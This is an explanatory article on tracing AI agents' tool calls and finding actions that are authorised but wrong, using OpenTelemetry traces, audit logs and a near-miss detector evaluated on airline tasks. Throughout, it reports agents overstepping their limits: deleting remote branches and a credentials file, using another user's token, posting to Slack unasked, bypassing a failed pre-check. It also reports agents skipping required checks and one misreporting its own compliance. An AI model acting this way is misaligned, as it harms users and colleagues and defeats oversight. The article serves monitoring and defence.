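# Tool-Call Tracing and Near-Miss Review for AI Agents: Early Warning of Actions That Are Authorised but Wrong

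## Agents, permissions and actions that are allowed but wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. An agent that edits code, manages bookings or runs commands on shared servers needs real permissions, and it can do damage without exceeding them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by the AI developer Anthropic about its coding agent, Claude Code, describes one case from the company's internal log of such incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository; local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern to select some of them, and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only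 the local ones.

Most agents work through the same cycle. The software around the model passes it the user's request. The model responds with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle in Codex and notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

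Listing branches is a read-only call, which fetches information without changing anything. Deleting them is a state-changing call (papers also write "mutating call"), which changes something outside the model. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author label which kind it is, and by default treats an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), states that all these labels are only hints.

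A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from request to end. A trace is the stored record of a run, and its timed entries are called spans. The trace of the branch episode would contain the request, the listing and the deletion, but quite possibly no error, because a delete command is valid when the account has the right to delete.

### Three questions about one action

Saying the agent was "allowed" to delete those branches could mean that its permissions allowed the deletion, that the written policy allowed it, or that the user wanted it. An action is authorised but wrong when the permissions allow it but the written policy does not, or the user does not want it. "Authorised but wrong" is a description, not an established term. Researchers use the terms "overeager actions", "silent policy violations" and "latent failures" for overlapping sets of cases.

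Software decides what an agent is permitted to do from the account's credentials and any rules the user has set. Claude Code allows file reads and searches without asking, and before auto mode it asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, but approval from someone who accepts nearly every prompt is poor evidence of what they want.

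A written policy is a document that the model has to read and apply. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) studied agents that serve the customers of a simulated airline, where the rules may permit a cancellation with a refund only within 24 hours of booking or if the customer bought travel insurance. If an uninsured customer asks for one on the third day, the policy forbids what the customer wants. Deleting the branches, by contrast, can be unwelcome even when no written rule forbids it.

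Agents fail to follow such documents in several ways. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long sets of standing instructions, describes runs in which the agent skipped a required check and carried on as though it had passed, and others in which the agent made the check, retrieved the right facts and then acted against them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers cases where the agent cannot see the decisive fact, such as that a document is restricted or that a recipient is no longer active. The user may be authorised to invoke the tool, so no permission check fails in these cases either.

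The user's wishes are the hardest of all this to pin down. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal version. Let A be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Then, for an operation op:

Overeager(op) ⇔ op ∉ A, and op either changes state or reads from a sensitive location

The researchers fix the list of sensitive locations beforehand, including SSH keys and shell history. The judgement depends almost entirely on how "implicitly" is read, because users don't spell out every step of a task. Anthropic reads the user's authority narrowly. It counts whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. Applying that reading to every step would produce the same stream of prompts that people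 already click through. The narrow reading is workable because Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the project folder and applies it only to actions with more potential for damage.

In a case much like the one with the branches, Qu and colleagues gave agents a folder of five files and a casual request to tidy up. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, an old-looking settings file, held the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted it. They still completed the surface task, so a benchmark that scores only task completion would count these runs as successes.

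Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt declared the scope of consent. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the declaration and 17.1% without it. They conclude that a test which states the boundary does not measure whether the agent can infer one. One could equally read the result as evidence that stating the boundary helps, though users rarely do so. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across twenty pairings of agent and model. Its scenarios are designed to elicit this behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

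### Why no error appears

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, trace the lack of an error to the tools themselves. They studied the airline part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service agents, where a cancellation tool may check that the reservation exists and then set its status to cancelled. The tool doesn't check the fare class, the time since booking, the insurance or whether any flights have already been flown, all of which matter under the policy. Such a tool is permissive, meaning it executes any well-formed call, even one that the written policy forbids. A retail tool that first checks whether the order is still pending instead returns an error for a forbidden cancellation and changes nothing.

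In airline tasks run with gpt-4o-mini, a small model, 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed left the database wrong without producing a tool error. In such cases, the agent may well tell the customer that the task is done. An agent that completes a task correctly once may also fail it on the next attempt. This agent succeeded on 29.6% of attempts, but it completed only 8% of the tasks correctly on all five attempts.

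A stronger model, gpt-5.2, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts in the same set-up. When the researchers put four automatic checks in front of its tools, the checks still rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. Some of these rejections may be false alarms, because an audit had found that one of the four checks was right in only 5% of the cases where it fired. The gpt-5.2 result has also not been replicated, unlike the small model's. It is reasonable to think that better models break policy less often, but these results give no good reason to think that they have stopped.

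A trace can hold the call and its arguments, and anyone who compares those with the policy and the booking record can find the violation. Reddy and colleagues' own checks make this comparison before the call runs. Their statement that nothing in the trace reveals which outcome a run produced is right for error flags, but not for a trace that holds these details. A user's wishes can't be checked as neatly, because a programmer can write the 24-hour rule into the cancellation tool, but nobody can write what a particular user meant by "old" into a version-control program.

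### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what the action will touch, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy or somebody else's branch as its own.
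- Prompt injection: an attacker has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. In its March post Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Actions that are authorised but wrong come mainly from overeagerness and honest mistakes. These are also what Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch. Auto mode, whose launch on 24 March Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recorded the same day, puts a second model in front of the riskier actions to judge whether each one matches what the user asked for. (In Anthropic's own test it let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions.)

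Honest mistakes and overeagerness are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's summary of the branch episode describes a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake, but attributes it to overeagerness. The tool calls alone would look the same in either case. Prompt injection can also work entirely through permissions that the agent properly holds, but it involves an adversary, and defences against adversaries raise problems of their own. Even this distinction is not always clear. *HANDBOOK.md* describes agents that obeyed an official-sounding message in their working environment from someone who had no authority to give the order, although no attacker was involved.

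In the other examples that Anthropic adapted from its log, agents go wrong at different points in a run. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for access, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Every call in the search was read-only, so a rule that covers only state-changing calls would miss it. The definition from Qu and colleagues includes sensitive reads, so it covers the search.

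Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February 2026, gives two examples of what such searches can lead to. When asked to submit a code change while not logged in to GitHub, the model found and used an access token that it knew belonged to another user. In the other case, it found a Slack token on a machine where it had deliberately been given broad permissions. It then posted in a public channel from its user's account, although the user had not asked for the message.

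Another user said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user did want a job deleted but had not specified which one, and the job the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

The agent that was trying to share a script for debugging chose GitHub Gist, a service outside the company, and wrote a command to post it there. The command is routine for code that the user is happy to publish. It would look the same whether or not this script was confidential, because that depends on the user and the company.

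In the last example, an error did appear when a deployment failed its pre-check. The agent then retried with a flag that skips verification. Many tools have such a flag, so a reviewer who looked only at the second call would see a valid command. To recognise the fault, the reviewer would also need to see that the call came after a failed check.

### Near misses

Safety engineers use "near miss" for an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not, whether luck or a barrier prevented it. An incident is an event in which the harm or the unauthorised effect occurred. Agents produce two kinds of near miss.

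A skipped check is a near miss in which the agent acted without looking up a fact the rules required it to check, but the outcome was still right. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says he made it that morning. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is exactly what it should be under the policy. They also wrote a request to a clinic's booking assistant in which the caller mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Virtually all the agents went ahead without verifying the membership. On the airline tasks, they found skipped checks in 8–17% of the runs that involved state-changing calls.

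The cancellation was wrong even though its result was right, because the policy makes cancellation depend on the booking date, and the agent had only the customer's word for that date. If another customer made the same claim falsely, the agent would make the same calls in the same order, and the result would be an incident.

A stopped action is a near miss in which the agent attempted a harmful call that was blocked, failed or timed out. In its August post, Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An action blocked this way may still be authorised in the narrow sense that the account has the access rights to perform it, because auto mode assesses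 danger and the user's wishes rather than access rights.

A stopped action usually leaves a refusal or an error message in the trace, but a skipped check shows up as a missing read-only call, which readers won't notice unless they know the policy.

They also have different standing in the literature. Rabinovich and colleagues use "near miss" only for skipped checks, and treat "latent failure" as a synonym. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later paper on keeping agents within policy, adopts their usage and counts only state-changing calls that executed successfully, which leaves out blocked attempts and tool errors. That count excludes the episode with the two thousand pods, while a log of blocked commands would not include the airline agent that never looked up the date.

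## What a tool-call trace records and leaves out

Finding a wrong action afterwards depends on what the software around the agent recorded during the run. Suppose an airline allows refunds only within 24 hours of booking or with insurance. A customer writes: "Please cancel booking K7M2QX and refund me. I made it this morning." The agent tries to look up the booking, but the request times out. It tries again and receives a record showing that the booking is three days old and uninsured, but cancels it anyway.

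The software opens a span when an operation begins and closes it when the operation ends. Each span carries the identifier of the whole trace, an identifier of its own and, except for the first span, the identifier of its parent, which is the span that started it. This run produces eight spans:

| Span | Parent | Seconds | In the trace by default | Only with content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
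| 1. invoke_agent airline-support | none | 0.0–9.4 | agent name and version, conversation identifier | customer's message, policy text |
| 2. chat model-x | 1 | 0.1–1.5 | model, token counts, reason for stopping (tool call) | request to look up K7M2QX |
| 3. execute_tool get_booking | 1 | 1.5–4.5 | error: timeout | argument: K7M2QX |
| 4. chat model-x | 1 | 4.5–5.4 | as in span 2 | request to look up K7M2QX again |
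| 5. execute_tool get_booking | 1 | 5.4–5.7 | no error | argument: K7M2QX; result: bought three days ago, no insurance |
| 6. chat model-x | 1 | 5.7–7.1 | as in span 2 | request to cancel K7M2QX |
| 7. execute_tool cancel_booking | 1 | 7.1–7.5 | no error | argument: K7M2QX; result: cancelled |
| 8. chat model-x | 1 | 7.5–9.3 | model, token counts, reason for stopping (finished) | message telling the customer that the refund is coming |

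Without the last column, the trace would look the same as one in which the booking was four hours old and the cancellation was correct. A reviewer could still tell from the names and order of the calls if an agent never looked up a booking, but not if it looked up the wrong one.

The tool spans are children of the agent span, not of the model calls that requested them. A separate call identifier links each tool call to the model's request, and it appears on the tool span and in the model's output message. That message belongs to the last column, so with content capture off, a reviewer has to match requests to executions by their order. This works here, but it becomes guesswork when the model requests several tools at once.

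### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The span names in the table follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. These conventions fix the name and meaning of each field so that one company's software can read another's traces. The code that produces the spans is called instrumentation.

Two operations matter most for reviewing an agent's actions. For `invoke_agent`, which starts an agent on a task, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* asks for the agent's name and version and for a conversation identifier, where the software has them. For `execute_tool`, which runs a tool, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight fields in its April 2026 text:

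- The operation name is always required.
- An error class, such as "timeout", is required if the call failed.
- The tool's name, description and type and the call identifier are recommended.
- The arguments and the result are opt-in, so instrumentation leaves them out unless the operator asks for them.

None of the eight fields marks a call as read-only or state-changing. The "type" field separates tools by where they run and whether they query a data store, so an operator who wants to find every state-changing call has to keep a separate list of the tools that make them. The result field is meant only for successful calls. When a call fails, the tool span holds the class of error, and any longer explanation from the tool is probably recorded only in the next message to the model, and recording that message is also opt-in.

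Model-call spans record both the model that the application requested and the model that produced the response, which can be a more specific version. If an agent's behaviour changes suddenly but its code is the same, these records are a sensible place to look.

The conventions are still changing. In May 2026 they had "Development" status, and Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* warned that names and structures might change. Greptime sells a database for such data, but the specification's own pages also give their status as "Development". Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that in June the project moved the generative AI conventions out of its core collection and into a separate repository, semantic-conventions-genai. The old address now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, pointing to the new one.

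On 21 August, the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention a stable release either, but they are only a few lines long and could have omitted one.

An unstable format can cause searches for violations in traces to fail unnoticed. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced a separate event for each chat message with three combined fields, but OpenTelemetry said existing instrumentation should keep emitting the older format unless the operator opts in to the new one. A detector that looks for the new fields in an old-format trace finds nothing and reports no error. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, described teams that believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were using an older format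 or one outside the specification.

An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). An operator can tell the two apart by regularly planting a forbidden call in a test run and checking that the detector finds it.

### From the agent to the tool server

Many tools run on a separate server, often one that uses the Model Context Protocol. The agent's side records a span for the request it sends, and the server can record another for the work it does. To join them, the agent's side attaches the trace identifier and the identifier of its own span to the request, in a standard format called W3C Trace Context. The server reads both and opens its span as a child of the agent's. Greptime gives the resulting tree for a support agent that looks up a customer's orders:

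- invoke_agent support-router
  - chat gpt-4o
  - tools/call query-orders (recorded by the agent's side)
    - tools/call query-orders (recorded by the server)
  - chat gpt-4o

If either side omits the identifiers, the result is two unconnected traces, one recording the customer and the request, and the other the database query the server ran to carry it out. Even when the identifiers pass correctly, the server's operator may keep its spans in its own store, so an airline that uses another company's booking server might never see them.

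Under these conventions, span names begin with "tools/call" for remote calls and "execute_tool" for local ones, so a search for one prefix misses the other kind of call. The operation name is a safer field to search, because the agent's side sets it to `execute_tool` for both. When a tool call already has a span, the protocol's instrumentation is supposed to add its fields to that span instead of creating a duplicate, which could make a report count one deletion as two. The server's span and its parent span also describe the same call, so a count should include only one of them.

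### What a reviewer needs besides

Engineers built tracing to find out what was slow and what failed. Somebody who wants to know whether the airline agent was right to cancel needs further facts, most of which have no field of their own on the tool span:

- The user's exact request. The model's input messages contain it, but only with content capture on. A paraphrase won't do, because the branch deletion in Anthropic's log turned on whether "clean up old branches" covered the remote ones.
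- The version of the policy. The policy's text is in the trace if the application sends it to the model as instructions and the operator captures those. The agent's version number helps only if somebody changes it whenever the policy changes. Without either, a reviewer in October may judge a July cancellation by October's refund rules.
- The permissions in force. Administrators change access rights, and users switch between modes that ask for approval and modes that skip it. Whether a call was authorised depends on the settings at that moment.
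- The state before and after a write. "Cancelled" is a result, but it leaves out the booking details on which the policy depends. An earlier look-up may contain some of them, although another process could have changed the booking in between.
- Any approval or refusal. A useful entry identifies who or what decided (the user, a standing setting or a second model) and includes the exact command that was up for decision.

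Refused calls need careful recording because they are the evidence that an action was stopped. If a guard (a small program that checks a proposed call against a rule) rejects a call before the tool starts, the software may never open a tool span. The attempt then appears only as a request in the model's output message. If content capture is off, that request isn't stored and the near miss goes unrecorded.

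Operators can add their own fields for all of this, though other companies' software won't recognise them. The conventions include an event for an evaluator's verdict, with a score and a label, which could also carry a guard's verdict. They provide much less information about why the agent acted. Wang points out that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, and version 1.41 added only a count of the tokens used for it. A reviewer trying to distinguish an honest mistake from overeagerness will usually have to work from the request, the results the agent had received and what it did next.

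### Runs, text and effects that go missing

Busy systems rarely keep every trace. Some select which runs to keep at the start, before anyone can know whether a run will include a deletion. Others select at the end, and commonly keep the runs that were slow or produced errors, plus a small share of the rest. This second method is poorly suited to catching actions that are authorised but wrong, because most of them look like ordinary successes.

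Suppose that an operator keeps every run with an error and 1% of the others, and that ten wrong cancellations happen without an error. The chance that even one of them survives is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The invented run at the top of this section would be kept, but only because a harmless look-up happened to time out. A better rule keeps every run that contains a state-changing call or a read from a sensitive location. The operator can apply this rule only after the run has finished, and needs a reliable list of what each tool does. The protocol's own labels are a weak basis for that list because they are only hints.

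Traces can also lose text. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to shorten messages, and warns that captured content may exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces. If the agent in the branch episode had listed nine hundred branches and the trace kept only the first hundred, a reviewer could see the delete pattern but not tell what it matched. Text can also be lost before it reaches the model, because many agents shorten long tool results. An agent that never received line 600 of a result made a different mistake from one that received it and ignored it. To distinguish these cases, the software should record where it cut a result and how long the original was.

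Some tool calls never get a span. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry recommends that developers add spans by hand for calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover. A trace may therefore omit calls to a tool that somebody added in a hurry, with no sign that they are missing.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. If the second agent runs in the same process and the framework produces spans for it, they normally join the same trace. When the second agent is remote, the caller's trace has a span showing when the call started and ended. A reviewer can follow what happened in between only if the remote service keeps records, passes the trace identifiers along and shares those records. The second agent may also receive the first agent's summary of the task instead of the user's words, so a reviewer needs both texts to see where the scope widened.

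Scripts hide effects in another way. A coding agent may write a file called cleanup.sh in one call and run it in the next. The trace records the run as a single span with the argument "bash cleanup.sh", and the span before it may include the file's contents. But what the script deleted depends on which files existed when it ran, so that one span could represent thousands of deletions or none.

A timeout leaves a similar doubt, because the caller stopped waiting but the server may have finished the job a second later. If span 7 had timed out, a reviewer could not tell from the trace alone whether the cancellation was a stopped action or an incident.

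### Records that the agent's own process writes

Instrumentation usually runs inside the same program as the agent loop and commonly holds spans in memory until it sends them in a batch. If the program crashes, the last few spans can be lost, and those may be the ones that matter most. An agent with a shell may also be able to delete local log files or change the setting that turns on content capture. An agent asked to "free up some disk space" could easily delete the logs without any intent to deceive.

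The usual remedy is to send each entry promptly to a store where the agent's account can add entries but cannot change or delete them. A hash chain makes later tampering detectable. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, then the store computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two texts end to end. Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and every one after it, so anybody who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The chain gives no protection against a record that was false when it arrived, or against one that never arrived. OpenTelemetry also lets the operator install a hook that edits messages before the software stores them. That is useful for removing passwords, but it means that a stored message may differ from what the model actually received.

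To detect omissions and false entries in a trace, the reviewer needs a record from a separate source. A database can keep an audit log of the statements it executes, whichever program sent them. An operating system can report which programs start and which files they open or delete. On Linux, this reporting often relies on eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the system's core when chosen events occur. OpenTelemetry's own eBPF product, which reached version 1.0.0 in 2026, observes running applications without changes to their source code.

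| Record | Who writes it | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | the agent's own process | the request, the order of the steps, what the model received | effects inside scripts, tools without instrumentation |
| Tool server's spans | the tool's operator | what the server did with the call | the conversation that led to it |
| Database audit log | the database | statements that reached the data, from any program | the user's wishes; often which run was responsible |
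| Operating-system tracing | the machine's core software | programs started, files opened or deleted | the meaning of the action; work on other machines |

Outside records show what changed but little about why. An audit log can confirm that the status of K7M2QX changed to "cancelled" and, with the right configuration, also holds the earlier values, but it has no field for the customer's claim to have booked that morning. A reviewer therefore needs both the trace and the outside record, and can partly automate the comparison by matching the writes in the agent's traces against those the database logged for the agent's account in the same period. A write that appears only in the database log reached the data without being traced, perhaps through a script. If a write appears only in the traces, it either did not take effect or went somewhere else.

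When forty agents and a nightly maintenance job share one database account, nobody can tell which run made a logged write. Separate accounts solve most of this problem. Passing the trace identifier with each database statement solves more of it, and Datadog says the eBPF product can now add trace identifiers to the logs that services already write. Administrators also have to keep the outside records beyond the agent's control, because an audit log that the agent's account can switch off is little more independent than the trace.

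### The cost of keeping everything

By default, the conventions leave out most of what a reviewer would want, including the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for this: storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Operators can instead record this content in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference on the span.

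Volume grows faster than one might expect. A model call's input normally includes the whole conversation so far, so the span for each call repeats everything in the spans before it. If every step adds c kilobytes and the run has n model calls, the inputs take up

c × n(n + 1) / 2 kilobytes

If each step adds 2 kilobytes and a run makes 200 calls, which is plausible for a coding agent, the run takes up about 40 megabytes. Storing each message once would take 400 kilobytes. A separate store can do this by keeping one copy of each message and listing references to it, though the April 2026 text still contained a to-do note to document a common way of writing such references.

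Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, the hook that uploads content to the separate store should run even if sampling drops the span. Reviewers can then still read the text of a run whose trace was dropped. But if the only reference to that text was on the dropped span, they will need another index, such as the conversation identifier, to find it.

Recording personal data is the more serious problem. A customer-service trace contains names, travel plans and anything else people type into the chat, and the specification warns that messages are likely to include such information. It has a separate warning for arguments and results. With full capture, the agent in Anthropic's log that searched configuration files for other tokens would have left a copy of every token it found in the trace store. Anyone with access to traces could then have read them, so the record of the near miss would itself have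 been a security problem.

Removing secrets before storing a trace helps, as long as the removal doesn't erase the evidence. If the software replaces each token with a fingerprint computed with a secret key, a reviewer can't use the token but can still see that the one from the configuration file is the one the agent used two calls later. Names and booking references can be replaced the same way. Free text is harder to clean, because no pattern reliably matches everything private that a customer might mention.

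Keeping traces for months helps with investigating incidents that come to light long after the run. Deleting them early protects privacy, and European data-protection law permits an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. A reasonable compromise is to keep each trace's span names, times, identifiers and errors for a long period and to delete its content sooner, unless a guard or a reviewer has flagged the run. This depends on flagging the right runs before their content is deleted. Without its content, the trace of the K7M2QX run shows only a look-up followed by a cancellation, and a detector written later cannot recover the age of the booking from that.

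## Finding skipped checks in runs that ended well

Suppose the customer with booking K7M2QX really had booked that morning. In one run the agent looks up the booking before cancelling it, and in another it cancels on the customer's word alone. Both runs leave the database in the same state, with the reservation marked "cancelled".

Benchmarks such as τ²-bench score a run by comparing the final database with a correct answer prepared in advance, the gold state. This catches a cancellation that the rules forbid, because the booking is still active in the gold state. It can't distinguish the two runs above, because it doesn't examine the steps the agent took. Some benchmark tasks test whether the agent will break the rules, but many are ordinary requests, on which an agent that accepts customers' claims without checking them scores as well as one that checks.

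### Replaying the guards on a finished trace

Rabinovich and colleagues find the missing look-up using ToolGuard, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. ToolGuard uses language models to turn a policy document into guards, which here are short Python functions attached to the state-changing tools. The guards were designed to block calls at run time, but they can also run afterwards on a stored trace. The guard for the 24-hour rule fetches the booking record with a read-only tool, compares the booking time with the current time, and returns "true" if less than 24 hours have passed. The method relies on the inference that if the guard can't decide without that record, the agent probably couldn't have decided properly without it either.

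The detector works through a trace as follows:

1. Find each state-changing call and note its arguments.
2. Load the guards for that tool and run them with those arguments.
3. When a guard reaches a read-only call, work out which other read-only calls would have supplied the same fact.
4. Search the part of the trace before the state-changing call for any of them.
5. If the search finds none, flag the state-changing call.
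6. Count the run as a near miss if it contains a flagged call and its final state matches the gold state.

In symbols, let F(m) be the set of facts that the guards for a state-changing call m have to fetch, and let E(f) be the set of read-only calls that would supply fact f. Then:

flag(m) ⇔ for some f in F(m), no call in E(f) comes before m

The third step prevents many false alarms, because agents can learn the same fact in different ways. An agent can learn that a reservation is business class from the full reservation record, from a tool that returns only the cabin type, or from a list of all the customer's reservations. It can learn that a flight is available from a status tool or from a search that lists the flights between two cities.

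Here is the method on the two truthful K7M2QX runs, with the booking made three and a half hours before the request:

| | Run with the look-up | Run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the trace | get_booking(K7M2QX), cancel_booking(K7M2QX) | cancel_booking(K7M2QX) |
| State-changing call | cancel_booking(K7M2QX) | cancel_booking(K7M2QX) |
| Fact the guard needs | booking time of K7M2QX | booking time of K7M2QX |
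| Search of the earlier trace | finds get_booking(K7M2QX) | finds no tool call that supplies it |
| Flag | no | yes |
| Final state | matches the gold state | matches the gold state |
| Verdict | properly informed | near miss |

The customer's statement that he booked that morning does not count as a look-up, and neither does the agent's own account. *HANDBOOK.md* calls the agent's self-report the least reliable item in the trace, and cites a run in which a Gemini model described its "strict" compliance case by case although it had got the cases wrong.

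In the original K7M2QX run, the agent looked up a booking that was three days old and cancelled it anyway. The search finds the look-up and raises no flag, but the guard returns "false" for a three-day-old date. A detector therefore has to record from each replay both whether the agent had the fact and whether the rule allowed the call. Rabinovich and colleagues use the same guards for both checks, and count explicit violations separately. The replay also has to use the time of the original call. Otherwise, running the guard a week later will make every cancellation look late.

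The first five steps don't need a gold state, so a company can run them on live traffic, where nobody has prepared a correct answer. The flagged runs will then include some that ended badly and some that ended well by luck, and the guard's result helps tell them apart.

Rabinovich and colleagues tried two ways of doing the search. In the first, a language model is given the tool descriptions and the trace, and is asked to reconstruct what the missing look-up would have returned, using only earlier tool results. In the second, a language model writes search code once, in advance, so that people can read and repair it. The code looks for an exact match, then for another tool's result with the same information, and calls the real tool only if it finds neither.

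Both sets of instructions accept incomplete matches. An earlier result that contains a flight's number and origin but not its status might count as a look-up of that flight, even though the guard depends on the status. This reduces false alarms but may clear some calls that should have been flagged.

### Results on fifty airline tasks

The test used the airline part of τ²-verified, a version of the benchmark in which other researchers had corrected errors in the tasks and the database. Six models attempted each of the 50 tasks four times, which gave 200 runs per model, and GPT-4.1 played the customers. In the table, the number of near misses and the last column are arithmetic from the published rates:

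| Model | Runs with a state-changing call | Near misses | Share of all 200 runs | Share of runs with a state-changing call | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17 | 8.5% | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 7.0% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 6.0% | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 7.0% | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 7% |
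| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 12 | 6.1% | 8.4% | 16% |

Rabinovich and colleagues prefer to measure skipped checks as a share of runs with a state-changing call. An agent that only answers a question, or rightly refuses, has no opportunity to skip a check before a change, so including such runs lowers the rate even if the agent is no more careful. Measured their way, the rate ranges from 8.6%, for GPT-oss-120b, to 17.3%, compared with 4% to 8.5% of all runs. That range leaves out Qwen's 8.4%, which the researchers treat with caution because the model kept making changes that the task didn't call for or the policy forbade.

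Only runs that ended well can count as near misses, but the rate's denominator also includes runs that ended badly. Qwen made state-changing calls in 144 runs, but only about 78 of its runs succeeded, so the failed runs in its denominator lower its rate. Dividing by successful runs instead moves Qwen from the lowest rate to roughly level with the highest. The ideal denominator would be successful runs with a state-changing call, but the published figures don't include that number.

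The differences between models are also less certain than they look in the table. For GPT-5-chat, 17 near misses in 98 runs give a standard 95% interval of about 11% to 26%. For GPT-oss-120b, 8 in 93 give about 4% to 16%. These intervals overlap, and the true uncertainty is larger because four attempts at the same task are not independent observations.

GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of explicit policy violations, at 12% of runs, and the highest rate of near misses. The two rates showed no clear relationship across the six models. An operator who chose a model by its violation count would have learned little about how often it skipped checks in runs that ended well, at least on these tasks.

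### How accurate the detector is

One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, 200 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 200 from Kimi K2.5, and found near misses in 7% of each set. The team then compared four versions of the detector with these labels. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real near misses, and recall is the share of real near misses that the detector flags. Each cell gives the result for Claude's runs first and Kimi's second:

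| Search method | Model that wrote the code or did the search | Near-miss rate it reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7%, 7% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generated code | GPT-5.1-Codex | 17%, 20% | 0.41, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Direct search | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7%, 10% | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.78, 1.00 |
| Direct search | GPT-5.1-Codex | 5%, 7% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 1.00 |

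The team used the first version for its main results. The second would have given rates two to three times too high, because its code, written by GPT-5.1-Codex, often failed to find look-ups that were in the trace. It wrongly flagged only about 11% to 14% of the clean runs, but near misses are so rare that most of its flags were false.

A perfect score on 400 runs is weaker evidence than it sounds because those runs contained only about 28 near misses. A detector that overlooks 10% of near misses would still find all 28 about 5% of the time. The team also used the same runs to score four versions of the detector and pick the best one, and the labelled runs don't cover the other four models. Only one person labelled the runs, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. These limitations don't make the 8.6% to 17.3% range implausible, but anyone who builds such a detector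 should label some of their own traces before trusting its counts.

The guards can also be wrong. If ToolGuard leaves out a rule or misreads it, the detector will miss every skipped check that the rule required, or flag calls that broke no rule. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates compliance tests from written manuals, offers a possible safeguard. It has a language model write a set of checks for each task and, separately, a formal description of what the manual permits. A solver, a program that searches exhaustively for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls that one version allows and the other forbids. Each such sequence shows that at least one version contains an error, which the system tries to repair.

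People still had to remove some bad checks by hand. Some required a delivery address to match exactly, so "London, United Kingdom" would have failed a check for "London, UK". In another case, the scenario gave a city name, but the flight tool required an airport code. The solver could not catch such errors because the checks were logically consistent with the manual. A reviewer who saw only the verdict would have concluded that the agent never made a required call.

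### One domain and a tool the researchers added

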